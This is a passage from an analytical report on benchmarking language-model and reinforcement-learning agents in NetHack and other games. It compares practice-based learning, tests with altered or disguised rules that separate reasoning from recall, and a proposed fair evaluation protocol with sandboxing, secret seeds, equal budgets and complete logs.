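Practice on the test version added 54.1 points, and practice on other versions added 30.5. A little over half of the benefit carried over, even though there were more practice attempts on the other versions. The share varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 scored 100 at finding a plant after either kind of practice, but at growing fruit it scored 78 after practising on the test version and 28.3 after practising on others. NetHack could resemble either task, so these results don't show how much of *PRO-LONG*'s gain depends on the seed.

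The same study included a MiniHack level, which *PRO-LONG* cites as an earlier test of learning across games. The hero has to pick up a key, unlock a door, use a potion or ring to levitate, and cross lava to reach the goal. Nottingham and colleagues randomised the positions of the hero, the objects and the staircase in every game so that the agent couldn't memorise a path. The agent, running on GPT-4 Turbo, learned as follows:

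1. After each game, a program looks for short sequences of two to five steps that resemble sequences from earlier games. It prefers those that led to high rewards.
2. The model turns each chosen pair of sequences into a skill, which consists of a goal and a list of instructions.
3. In later games, the agent receives up to three skills that fit its current situation.
4. The program deletes a skill if the rewards that follow its use aren't above zero.

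After every ten practice games, up to a total of 30, the researchers froze the skills and had the agent attempt the level ten times. Separating practice from testing avoids the problem with best-so-far scores, because test scores can go down as well as up. The agent outperformed both an agent that didn't learn between games and one that reflected on its failures by 40%.

The agent often learned modest things. One skill describes how to open a locked door by standing next to it, applying the key and confirming with *y*. GPT-4 Turbo had little need to learn that keys open doors, but it did need to learn which commands to send. Nottingham and colleagues found the skills especially helpful with unintuitive commands like this one. The improvement is good evidence that the agent learned from play, but in this case it mostly learned how to use the interface.

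### Learning from scratch at scale

Networks that start with random weights can also learn from one game to the next, but they need far more than five games. The best recent demonstration uses Craftax, a simpler game inspired by NetHack. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built it because they found NetHack and Minecraft too slow for much of this research.

*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes a network with 14 million parameters that trained for 20 billion steps. It learned to make armour, cast fireballs and fight its way to dungeon level 6, two levels above the final boss. Its return was 162, or 71% of the maximum.

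Craftax makes this possible by rewarding small steps. It has 67 achievements, from collecting wood to defeating the boss, and the agent receives a reward the first time it unlocks each one in a game. To measure how far chance alone would take an agent, Cornelisse had an untrained network play 1,000 games of up to 10,000 steps each. It entered the dungeon in about 0.4% of the games and never unlocked 53 of the achievements.

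The trained network got further because early successes make others possible. Once it often collects wood, for example, it has many more chances to stumble on something that requires wood. People also guided the network by choosing to reward making armour, but it still has to learn how to make armour and when doing so is worth the risk. Games can last 100,000 steps, so the decision that made a success possible may have come long before it.

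Even after very long training, agents can struggle with achievements that require many earlier steps. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) tested a network on Craftax-Classic, an easier version of Craftax, after 10 billion training steps. The network unlocked almost every achievement in nearly every game, but collected a diamond in only 35% of 10,000 games. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues had reported 90% of the best possible reward on the same version after one billion steps. An agent can therefore earn a high average reward while often failing at the few achievements that require the most preparation, and winning NetHack requires far more preparation than any of them.

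The amounts of practice differ enormously.

| Learner | Game | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with a log | NetHack, one seed per lifetime | five games, on the order of 24,000 actions | best game averages 24.5% progression |
| GPT-4 Turbo with learned skills | one MiniHack level | 30 games | 40% better than the comparison agents |
| Cornelisse's network | Craftax | 20 billion steps | 71% of the maximum return |
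| Amber Eye | Slay the Spire, a card game | 13.8 million games | 90 wins in 100 games |

The Craftax network took more than 800,000 times as many steps as an agent takes in a NetHack lifetime, but it had to learn everything from its rewards. GPT-5.6 had already learned English and facts about NetHack from its training text, so the difference in steps doesn't show that the language model learns faster.

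People also bring knowledge to a new game. *The Craftax Benchmark* reports that one of the game's creators played for about five hours before first unlocking every achievement in a single game. At five moves a second, that is 90,000 moves, less than 1/200,000 of the network's practice. This player already knew the mechanics extensively, so the comparison shows how much practice such knowledge can replace, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a person could discover the rules.

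The card-game result that 8e9f reports in *Amber Eye* needs a similar qualification. The network began with almost no knowledge of the game and trained for about a month on a desktop computer. It didn't know the seed in the test games. However, it chose each move by searching up to 262,000 positions, which requires a simulator that already contains the rules. The network had to learn which positions are good but not what each move would do, because the simulator could work that out.

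### What permanent death changes

In October 2026, four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon beat Minecraft by defeating its final boss, the Ender Dragon. According to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), the team needed 27 hours and 14 minutes and died 605 times, about once every 2.7 minutes. In NetHack, the first death would have ended the game.

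A dead Minecraft player comes back to life in the same world, where everything the team has built remains. Lost possessions can also be recovered for a few minutes. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve of the objects needed to open the way to the dragon, and a teammate picked them up two and a half minutes before they would have disappeared.

| | Possessions after death | World after death | Record of earlier attempts |
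|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft team | recoverable for a short time | the same, with all changes | shared notes and chat |
| NetHack agent with a log | lost | the same starting conditions | complete log |
| Ordinary NetHack player | lost | a new dungeon | the player's memory and notes |
| Standard *BALROG* agent | lost | a new dungeon | none |

Because the world persisted, the agents could practise the hardest part of the game repeatedly. The dragon killed them 69 times. Between attempts they wrote down rules, such as never to wait on the platform where players arrive and to approach the dragon only while it is perched. When the dragon got stuck, all four killed themselves by jumping into the void so that the empty area would reset.

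The team took 13 hours and 17 minutes to open the portal to the dragon. If each of the 69 deaths had sent the team back to the beginning, repeating that part would have taken about 917 hours, or 38 days, even if nobody had died on the way. A NetHack player who loses to a late enemy has to start over and build another strong hero each time before trying a new idea against that enemy.

The run is good evidence that agents can use failures to adjust their tactics, but weaker evidence that they can discover how an unknown game works. Faldor and colleagues note that Gemini knew a lot about Minecraft from its training. They also set the difficulty to Easy, ran the experiment only once, and gave the agents an interface that reported the dragon's internal state and blocks hidden behind solid rock.

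Prior knowledge didn't always help right away. Ten crystals on top of tall pillars heal the dragon, so players usually have to destroy them first. About 21 hours into the run, nearly eight hours after the portal opened, one agent pointed out that the crystals kept restoring the dragon to full health, and then worked out how to reach them by stacking dirt. Gemini's training data probably described the crystals, which would make this another case of a model failing to use prior knowledge. The team could take this long because neither deaths nor the passage of time undid its progress, and the first crystal it destroyed stayed destroyed.

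## Altered rules and unfamiliar games

Researchers can separate reasoning from recall by changing a game so that what a model learned about it in training no longer helps, keeping the reasoning about as hard, and comparing scores on the two versions. They can change the game in four main ways.

| Change | Example | What a model can still recall |
|---|---|---|
| New names or a new story | tic-tac-toe played with numbers | everything, if it recognises the game |
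| New rules in a known game | NetHack with the effects of two objects swapped | the old rules, which are now misleading |
| A recently released game | the sequel to a well-known card game | habits from similar games |
| A new game without instructions | ARC-AGI-3 | general ideas about how games work |

A lower score after the change is evidence of recall only if the changed game isn't harder for some other reason.

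### New names for old games

In General Game Playing, a program receives the rules of a game in a formal language and has to play it without preparation. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four language models the complete rules of 35 games, including chess and checkers. In one task, the model also received five moves and had to write out the resulting position. An answer counted as exact only if every detail was right.

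The researchers then disguised each game by replacing the names in its rules with numbered terms such as *term1*, unrelated English words such as "chair", or random strings. The table shows the share of exact answers.

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered terms | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
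| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild and conclude that the models can reason without familiar words. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still got more than half of the answers exactly right under every disguise, but not for GPT-OSS 120B, whose number of exactly right answers fell by at least three-quarters.

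Lost knowledge of the games can't explain the whole decline. All three disguises hide the same information, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with them differ by 12 percentage points. The researchers suggest that numbered terms are easy to confuse and that ordinary words have meanings that conflict with the rules. These problems probably also account for some of the drop from the original names. With numbered terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro's disadvantage grew from 8.9 points after one move to 18.1 points after ten, as one would expect if the names were hard to keep track of.

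The models were given the complete rules, so the study tests whether they can apply rules, not discover them. But they sometimes applied rules they hadn't been given. The description of a game called *farmers* omits two rules that common sense would suggest, under which a player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any other kind. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission. When the models had to work out positions, they applied the missing rules anyway, without saying so. A model could make the same mistake in an altered version of NetHack by applying rules it remembers from the original.

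### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

A disguise works only if the model doesn't see through it. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, checked this by restating tic-tac-toe in four ways:

- The first version replaces X and O with B and W and leaves out the name of the game.
- In the second, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Exactly eight sets of three numbers do so, and they correspond to the eight winning lines on the board.
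- The third adds 5 to every number, so the winning total becomes 30.
- The fourth turns the number game into a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in three jumps.

A perfect player would do equally well in every version. Each model played 100 games of each version against an opponent that never makes a mistake. Rada and Lisý counted how often the model chose one of the best available moves, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. They also searched summaries of the model's reasoning for the name of the game. The results for two of the nine models are below.

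| Version | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: best moves | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: named the game | GPT-5.4: best moves | GPT-5.4: named the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tic-tac-toe | 95.6% | not applicable | 98.1% | not applicable |
| New symbols | 95.0% | 99.8% | 97.1% | 49.4% |
| Numbers adding up to 15 | 99.1% | 92.2% | 100% | 58.0% |
| Numbers adding up to 30 | 99.1% | 25.6% | 99.5% | 43.5% |
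| River story | 70.3% | 18.9% | 99.1% | 71.1% |

Models often recognised the game, so Rada and Lisý warn that their disguises do not cleanly separate reasoning from recall. The percentages are minimums, since a model can recognise a game without naming it. The game with a total of 15 may have been familiar to the models, because the 3-by-3 magic square behind it is a famous puzzle, and several models played it better than ordinary tic-tac-toe.

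Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite provides the best evidence of reasoning. In the version with a total of 30, it named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its summaries, yet almost all its moves were among the best. In the river story it named the game nearly as often but played much worse, so recognition doesn't explain the difference in play. The story seems to have been harder for this model to follow.

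A model can also do more work to get the same score. GPT-5.4 played the river story as well as ordinary tic-tac-toe, but wrote about 3,600 tokens per move instead of 800. If the researchers had limited its output to 1,000 tokens per move, its score would probably have fallen, and they could have mistaken this for a loss of memorised strategy.

Knowing a game doesn't guarantee good play. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each played ten games of Connect Four, under its ordinary name and rules, against a search program that sometimes makes mistakes, and none of them won a game.

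Disguising NetHack would be much harder than disguising tic-tac-toe. A researcher would have to rename hundreds of monsters and objects, and a model might still recognise the game from its dungeon levels, hunger and prayer. The new names would also remove clues that don't depend on knowing NetHack. Someone who has never played it can guess that a can of grease makes things slippery, but not if the game calls it a can of *qevrol*. If an agent then did worse, the cause could be that it can no longer use spoilers or that it can no longer use the ordinary meanings of words. This problem doesn't arise with tic-tac-toe, because the restated rules still contain everything a player needs.

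### Swapping the effects of objects

Changing the rules is a stronger test than changing the names, because a model that recognises the game and relies on its memory will make mistakes. MiniHack is convenient for such a test because a researcher can put the hero in a small room with only the objects that matter. But MiniHack can't change what an object does, since the effects are part of NetHack's C code. The researcher would have to edit that code, recompile the game and run the MiniHack level in it.

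Suppose the hero is in a sealed room with a wand of digging and a wand of sleep, both identified. In ordinary NetHack, the wand of digging digs through the wall. In the altered game, the two wands have swapped effects, so an agent that aims the wand of digging at the wall releases a sleep ray, which can bounce back and put the hero to sleep. The table shows which wand different players would try first.

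| Player | Ordinary rules | Swapped rules, first game | Swapped rules, second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the rules and never adjusts | digging | digging | digging |
| Recalls the rules and learns from play | digging | digging | sleep |
| Recalls nothing and learns from play | either | either | sleep |

A player's behavior in the first game with swapped rules shows whether it has prior knowledge, and its behavior in the second shows whether it can learn. If ten separate agents with no record of earlier games all try the wand of digging first, chance is a poor explanation, since the probability of ten random choices between two wands all coming out that way is 1 in 1,024. An agent without memory between games can't show learning in the second game, but it can still try the other wand after the first one fails.

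Anyone who knows English would try the wand of digging first because of its name, so this choice isn't evidence that an agent knows NetHack spoilers. A better test would use a fact that the item's name doesn't reveal, such as that eating a dead lizard stops a hero from turning to stone. The researcher could transfer this effect from lizards to newts. If an agent that is turning to stone immediately eats the lizard, without having learned from the Oracle or a rumour that lizards help, it almost certainly knows the rule from outside the game.

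The researcher also has to decide whether to tell the agent that some rules may have changed. An agent that gets no warning can reasonably trust a rule that has always held, so a single failure is weak evidence about its reasoning. If the agent keeps making the same mistake after seeing the result or being warned, that is better evidence that recall is interfering with its reasoning.

### NetHack 5.0 as a natural experiment

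NetHack's developers sometimes change the rules themselves. An agent that follows an old rule, such as the earlier one about praying at one-seventh of maximum hit points, shows that it is using outdated knowledge. NetHack 5.0, released in May 2026, offers a new opportunity to test for this, because training data that ends before then contains far more about earlier versions.

A researcher could use the release notes and the source code to find rules that differ between 3.6.6 and 5.0, then put the same agent in situations where the difference matters. The agent would also need some situations that the changes don't affect, to show whether 5.0 is harder in general. Suppose it makes these percentages of good decisions:

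| Situations | Version 3.6.6 | Version 5.0 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected by a rule change | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Not affected | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

Outdated knowledge of the rules can't explain the 10-point decline in unaffected situations, so that decline is an estimate of how much harder the new version is for other reasons. Subtracting it from the 30-point decline in affected situations leaves 20 points that outdated knowledge could explain, assuming the general difficulty affects both groups equally. To check this, the researcher could give the agent the release notes. If outdated knowledge is the cause, the agent should regain most of the 20 points.

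No published work seems to compare the same agent on both versions. NLE runs 3.6.6, and GPT-6 Astra won on 3.6.7. Thacker's leaderboard result in 5.0 depended on a crash that duplicated items, so it doesn't show how well a model adapts to new rules. Running the same agent on both versions would not be very difficult, because an agent that plays through a text terminal, as Kenny's did, doesn't need NLE.

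This opportunity won't last, because newer models can learn the rules of 5.0 from its source code and from players' guides. Even models trained before the release may know some of the changes, since people may have discussed them beforehand. Researchers would therefore have to ask each model about the changed rules before the test.

### A card game and its sequel

Using a new game avoids the need to alter an old one. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) presents results from SpireClimb, a benchmark by the research group Epoch AI. *Slay the Spire* is a card game with the structure of a roguelike. The player fights a series of battles with a deck of cards, adds cards between fights, and must start over after dying. The agent plays by looking at the screen and clicking, so its results also depend on how well it can use a computer.

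The original *Slay the Spire* had its full release on 23 January 2019, according to TV Tropes' *Slay The Spire*, so players have had years to write about it. *Slay the Spire 2* came out in March 2026, according to *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, an account of an early live-streamed test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's researchers also tested models on the sequel because knowledge of the original could have affected the scores.

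GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the original's easiest setting. At the hardest setting, its win rate was higher in the sequel than in the original:

| Hardest setting | Original | Sequel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's win rate | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players' estimated win rate | 85% | about 95% |
| Astra's win rate as a share of the human rate | 20% | 37% |
| Astra's losses for each human loss | 5.5 | 13 |

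This doesn't mean that Astra plays the newer game better, because, as Mantell and Stewart point out, the sequel's hardest setting is easier. According to Untapped.gg's *Slay the Spire 2 Ascensions Guide*, the sequel has ten additional difficulty levels instead of twenty, and its designers removed several penalties, including lower maximum health and tougher enemy behaviour.

Comparing Astra with people should correct for this, but the result depends on whether the comparison uses wins or losses. In the sequel, Astra came closer to the best players in wins than it had in the original, but it fell further behind in losses, because people's losses fell by two-thirds and Astra's by only about a fifth. The results therefore don't show whether unfamiliarity hurt Astra.

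They do support Mantell and Stewart's more modest argument that models know less about the newer game and the best ones still did reasonably well, so their scores on the original probably didn't come from prior knowledge alone. But much of what Astra knew about the original would still have been useful in the newer game. In both games the player draws a hand of cards, has limited energy to play them, and must choose a route and build a deck. A model that had read advice to avoid weak cards and keep its deck small could apply it to cards it had never seen.

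It is also unclear how new the sequel was to Astra. The model was already playing NetHack in September 2026, six months after the sequel's release, but we can't tell from this when its training data ends. Players can document a new game quickly. *AgenticSTS* (2026), which describes a test of language-model agents on the sequel, cites a public database of the game's contents that was online by 23 May.

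A game's release date hardly matters for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, because the agent can become extremely familiar with a game that nobody has written about. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026), for example, describes agents that trained on the game's own code. To test such an agent on something new, researchers have to change the game after training ends.

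### Keeping a game unfamiliar

A less popular game may stay unfamiliar for longer than a famous sequel. Epoch AI recommends somewhat obscure games for this reason. It built another benchmark, EBR-bench, around the board game *Earthborne Rangers* to test whether a model improves with repeated play. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

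Improvement during a test is better evidence of learning than a high score. A model that had memorised a strategy guide would do well from the first game and have less room to improve. Prior knowledge can still speed up learning, just as someone who has played many board games picks up a new one more easily. This is a problem if the test is meant to measure what an agent can work out from observation alone, but not if it is meant to measure how quickly the agent can learn a new game.

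Even an obscure game becomes familiar once researchers publish transcripts of it. A more lasting solution for NetHack would be to change the rules for every test, just as the game already shuffles the appearance of potions. If a researcher prepared two versions of each of 20 rules and chose between them at random, there would be 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of rules. A model that had read about all 20 choices would still have to find out which versions applied in the current game.

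Some of these rule sets could be much harder than ordinary NetHack, for instance if they made common food poisonous. To help measure this, a researcher could update a written bot's code to match the new rules and have it play a few thousand games. If the bot did about as well as before, the altered game would probably be no harder for a player who knew the rules, and a language model's lower score would more likely reflect the need to discover them. But this check covers only the parts of the game that the bot can reach, so a test with AutoAscend, for example, would reveal little about changes to the final levels.

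People can provide a similar check. *AlphaDefect* (2026), a paper about an agent for *Slay the Spire 2*, cites work by Xiao and Yang in which the performance of language-model agents correlated with the difficulty human players reported. This suggests that human testers could warn researchers when an altered game has become unusually hard, although a correlation is not enough to correct each score exactly.

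### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 goes further by using new games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and goals by seeing the result of each action. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, describes the games as turn-based and abstract. They require only basic knowledge, such as that objects can move and block one another. Players don't need to remember game-specific facts like NetHack's use of dead lizards to cure petrification.

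ARC Prize measures how efficiently an agent learns by counting its actions. An agent that finishes a level in 40 actions and one that takes 4,000 would get the same result on a test of completion, but the first needed much less experience. For comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Excluding people who gave up probably makes the baseline harder to beat.

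With maximum reasoning and the harness that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. On average it used 51.7% fewer. Random or exhaustive search therefore does not explain its success well. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game.

Astra's notes and programs are further evidence that it worked out rules. It recorded the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the steps of its plans in a compact notation that it invented during play. In the harness from *PRO-LONG*, where it could also run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. Astra began with a pathfinding program, added rules for combat, and then wrote a model of the patrols. Another program compared the model's predictions with what happened in the game, a check that would be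 of little use to an agent that only recalled a solution.

On the same set of games, Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, so the games' unfamiliarity does not explain the gap. Results at other reasoning settings also show how much the harness mattered.

| Reasoning setting | Notes that the model chose to keep | Preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
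| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When Astra had only its own notes, its score depended heavily on the setting. Its worst score with its reasoning preserved was still 34 points above its best with notes alone. In this case, remembering what it had already worked out mattered far more than thinking longer about each move. Researchers comparing a familiar game with an unfamiliar one therefore need to use the same harness for both, or they may mistake a difference in memory for the effect of novelty.

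### From ARC-AGI-3 to NetHack

Astra did poorly in *BALROG*'s NetHack test, but in ARC-AGI-3 it learned the rules of many unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. This rules out the explanation that language models score poorly in NetHack because they can't discover rules they haven't read about. A short memory, the interface or something specific to NetHack is more likely to have held Astra back.

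The results are much weaker evidence of whether Astra could discover NetHack's rules. ARC Prize notes that its games are tightly limited in scope, have deterministic mechanics, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, an action that opens a door once will open it again under the same conditions, so a single careful experiment can settle a question. In NetHack, the same attack may hit or miss, and a player may need dozens of trials to tell a risky method from a safe one.

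NetHack also hides many effects an experimenter would want to see, such as the effect of a broken mirror on a later prayer. Strong results on games with visible effects don't show that an agent would suspect the mirror, or that it could test the idea safely, since the hero might die during the test.

The skill is most likely to carry over to parts of NetHack that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The castle tune is a good example because every guess gets immediate feedback. An agent that has never read about the drawbridge might work out what the gears and tumblers mean the way Astra worked out the controls in an ARC-AGI-3 game. The safe interval between prayers is harder to work out because the counter is hidden and a wrong guess can kill the hero.

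## What a fair evaluation protocol must control

A researcher comparing two NetHack agents may want to know which language model plays better, which complete system plays better, or which learning method works better. Each comparison needs different controls.

To compare models, a researcher has to keep the harness, the tools and the instructions the same. *BALROG* makes this easier by accepting two kinds of entry. A new model runs with the benchmark's own prompt, and a new prompting or reasoning strategy runs with an existing model.

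A comparison of whole systems only has to keep the game and the budget the same, so each team can choose its own model and build its own harness. Kenny's experiment tested a whole system, made up of GPT-6 Astra, the programs it wrote and the source code it could open.

A fair comparison of learning methods gives every agent the same final test and reports how much practice, recorded play and text each one used. Nobody can say how many steps of play are worth one page of a wiki, so a single ranking would mean little. Testing the agents after several different amounts of practice is more useful because it shows how fast each method improves.

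One benchmark can serve more than one purpose. ARC Prize will report ARC-AGI-3 results with two clearly labelled harnesses. The first is minimal and the same for every company's models, so that the models can be compared. The second uses the memory features that a model's provider designed for it, which comes closer to testing a whole system. Reporting both is sensible because a shared harness can suit one model much better than another.

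### Declaring what the agent can know

A NetHack result should come with a list of every source of outside knowledge:

- hints and rules in the agent's instructions
- files it can open, such as the Guidebook, wiki pages or the source code
- access to the internet
- helper functions that people wrote
- recorded games it trained on, and the date its training data ends

The 2020 rules for NLE cover some of this. Küttler and colleagues require researchers to report the permitted actions, any hard-coded sequences, the character, the game options and the number of seeds used in training. Their example of a game option is automatic pickup, which makes the hero collect objects without a command. The rules don't require researchers to report what an agent can read while it plays, but this hardly mattered for agents that couldn't understand text.

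A closed-book test also needs a technical barrier, because a language model with a command line might find the game's source code or data files on its own computer. *PRO-LONG* ran its agents in an isolated container with only Python's standard library. Running the game in a separate container, as the organisers of the 2021 NetHack Challenge did, is safer still.

People can also help during a run, so the report should state what they could do and what they did. Faldor and colleagues do this well in their account of the Minecraft run. Researchers could watch the agents on a live dashboard and pause or stop them at any time, but never needed to intervene. They had not scouted the world in advance, and they gave the agents no game-specific tools beyond the standard version of Mineflayer, a public library for Minecraft bots.

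### Fixing the harness

The tools in a harness can matter as much as the model. *PRO-LONG* gave GPT-5.5 a complete log of its actions in 25 ARC-AGI-3 games and varied only how it could use the log. The model scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% when it could also search them, 38.3% when it could also run Python, and 41.2% when it also had tools for writing and editing. A description such as "the agent had access to its history" would fit all four versions.

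The protocol must also hold constant how much recent text the model can see. When the researchers lowered this limit from 244,000 to 64,000 tokens, the agent without a log did worse, but the agent with one did not. The log would therefore look more valuable under a short limit than under a long one.

The protocol also needs a rule for invalid answers. When a model gives one, *BALROG* tells it that the action was invalid, records the error, and carries out a default action, such as doing nothing or moving north. In NetHack, an unintended step north can take the hero away from the stairs or towards a monster. Reporting the number of invalid answers helps readers distinguish a model that plays badly from one that often fails to name a legal action.

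### New dungeons and assigned characters

The organiser should choose the seeds after the agents are final and keep them secret until the test is over. Before the test, the organiser can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of seeds, a short code that would change if anyone altered a seed. Publishing the list afterwards lets anyone check that the organiser didn't swap difficult dungeons for easy ones.

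Every agent should play the same seeds, and no agent should play a seed twice, even in tests of learning between games, because it could reuse facts about that dungeon. An agent that writes its own tools can practise on other seeds before the test. The organiser then freezes the agent's tools and notes, unless the test is meant to measure improvement while it runs.

Two smaller conditions are specific to NetHack. The organiser should set the same date for every game, since a full moon or Friday the 13th affects Luck. The organiser should also turn off bones levels, where an earlier hero died and left possessions behind. A hero who finds one may face a dangerous monster or pick up equipment that another player collected.

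The organiser should assign the characters too. Ryan and colleagues criticise earlier wins for relying on beginner-friendly roles, and giving every agent each of the thirteen roles equally often would answer that criticism. A team can still test its agent only as a valkyrie, but it should say so when it reports the result.

### Equal budgets

An action limit must allow enough actions to win. *PRO-LONG* allowed 20,000 actions per game, which is plenty for comparing agents that usually die early. That may be too few for a complete game, since GPT-6 Astra's winning game lasted 37,140 turns. Actions and turns aren't directly comparable, because some commands take many turns and some turns need several keypresses. A test of winning could start with a limit of 100,000 actions and count any game that reaches it as a loss.

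Limiting actions doesn't limit how long a model thinks about each one, so the protocol needs a second limit on tokens or money. Raw token counts are misleading because providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. For the GPT models, *PRO-LONG* converts them into billed tokens:

billed = (input − cached) + 6 × output + 0.1 × cached

Cached tokens are input that the provider has recently processed and can reuse cheaply. Suppose a call has 100,000 input tokens, of which 90,000 are cached, and produces 2,000 output tokens. The billed total is 31,000 tokens: 10,000 for uncached input, 9,000 for cached input, and 12,000 for output. At GPT-5.5's price of $5 per million, the call costs about 16 cents. Without caching, an agent that sent the same input would be billed for 112,000 tokens, more than three times as many, even though it had the same information about the game.

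Giving every model the same reasoning setting doesn't equalise budgets either. In ARC Prize's tests with the minimal harness, GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098 at maximum reasoning and $49,791 with reasoning turned off, and it was less successful with reasoning off.

ARC-AGI-3 also makes efficiency part of the score. According to *PRO-LONG*, the score for a completed level is

level score = min((h / a)², 1.15)

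where h is the human baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%. This works for short puzzles, but it would be a poor rule for NetHack, where a careful player may spend hundreds of turns resting or checking for traps. A limit on actions leaves room for that kind of caution.

### Counting and publishing every game

Researchers should announce the number of games in advance and include every game that starts, even if the agent gets stuck or its harness crashes, since leaving those games out would favour unreliable systems. They should report averages before the best run, because the best run tends to look better the more games an agent plays.

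Every game also needs a published log. *PRO-LONG* could not fully compare its costs with those of Schema, another harness for ARC-AGI-3, because Schema's developers kept the better of up to two attempts at each game and released logs only for those. The retained runs cost $6,447, but nobody outside the project can work out the cost of all the attempts.

Complete logs also let others correct a comparison later. Arcgentica, a third harness, had a reported score of 36.1%, but the benchmark's scoring rules later changed. *PRO-LONG* rescored the released runs under the current rules and got 39.0%.

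In NetHack, an organiser can check a result by replaying the recorded keypresses in a game with the same seed and date. If the replay doesn't end the same way, the record is incomplete. A program can also search the agent's commands for web requests, attempts to open the source code, and long sequences copied from an earlier game. Neither check can detect facts the model remembers from training, so testing for recall requires an experiment.

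### The two-by-two manual experiment

In the central experiment, an agent plays NetHack under standard and altered rules, with and without a manual in each case. The manual must be complete and accurate for the version being played. If the altered game is harder only because the agent doesn't know the new rules, the manual should remove the disadvantage, but the disadvantage should remain if the new rules are harder even for a player who knows them.

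Let S be the score under standard rules and A the score under altered rules. A subscript 0 means that the agent has no manual, and a subscript 1 means that it has one. The part of the loss that the manual removes is

D = (S₀ − A₀) − (S₁ − A₁)

The following scores are invented. They give the share of games in which an agent reaches dungeon level 10.

| | No manual | With manual |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 60% | 64% |
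| Altered rules | 35% | 61% |
| Loss from altered rules | 25 points | 3 points |

The altered rules lowered the agent's score by 25 points when it had to rely on what it remembered or discovered, but by only 3 when it could read the rules, so D = 25 − 3 = 22 points. Most of the loss therefore came from missing or outdated knowledge.

If the score under altered rules with a manual had been 39% instead of 61%, the loss would have been 25 points in both columns and D would have been zero. That result could mean that the altered game is harder in itself, or that the agent ignored the manual, as earlier models ignored facts they could state correctly. To check whether the agent used the manual, the researcher can ask it about the changed rules while it has the manual and search the logs for decisions that contradict the manual. A scripted bot updated for the new rules provides another check on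 difficulty.

The manuals for the two sets of rules should have the same order, length and style, and differ only where the rules differ. A short list of changes would show the agent exactly where to look, while a complete manual would make it search through hundreds of ordinary rules as well. Reading the manual uses part of the agent's token budget, but this happens under both sets of rules, so the effect largely cancels out in D.

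All four groups should also receive the same warning that some rules may differ from published versions of NetHack. Without this warning, D partly measures how much the old rules mislead the agent, not only what it doesn't know and can't work out in time.

Scores near zero or 100% make the experiment uninformative. An agent that wins 1% of standard games can lose at most one percentage point when the rules change. Chen avoids this problem in *Slay the Spire* by reporting results at both the easiest and the hardest setting. NetHack has no such settings, so a researcher would need to score the agent on a milestone it reaches about half the time under standard rules.

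Measuring the loss in percentage points can also hide a difference. Suppose the altered rules reduce the score from 40% to 20% without a manual and from 80% to 60% with one. The loss is 20 points in both cases, so D is zero, but the agent lost half its successes without the manual and only a quarter with it. Researchers should publish all four scores so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the scale.

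### Adding a test of discovery

A large D shows that the agent depended on knowledge it didn't have, but not whether it can discover the missing rules. To test that, the evaluator has to let the agent without a manual play several games under the same altered rules, each with a new seed, and keep its notes between games. If it discovers the rules, its average should rise towards that of the agent with the manual.

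Suppose the agent's score in the invented example rises from 35% in the first game to 48% in the fifth. With the manual, it would have scored 61%. The agent therefore gained 13 points by playing, half of the 26 it would have gained from the manual.

Some of that gain could come from getting used to the interface or improving general tactics. A second agent should therefore play five games under standard rules, also without a manual. If it improves by 4 points, then about 9 of the 13 points can be attributed to discovering the altered rules, assuming that general practice helps equally in both games. The logs should also show the agent testing a rule or recording an unexpected result before it changes its play.

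### How many games are enough

The formula used earlier to compare two ways of handling a danger also works for the win rates of two agents. To tell a 10% win rate from a 30% one, with the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting the difference, each agent has to play

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.1)² = 58.8

games. This rounds up to 59, and a slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 62. A practical choice is 65 games per agent, because each of the thirteen roles can then appear five times.

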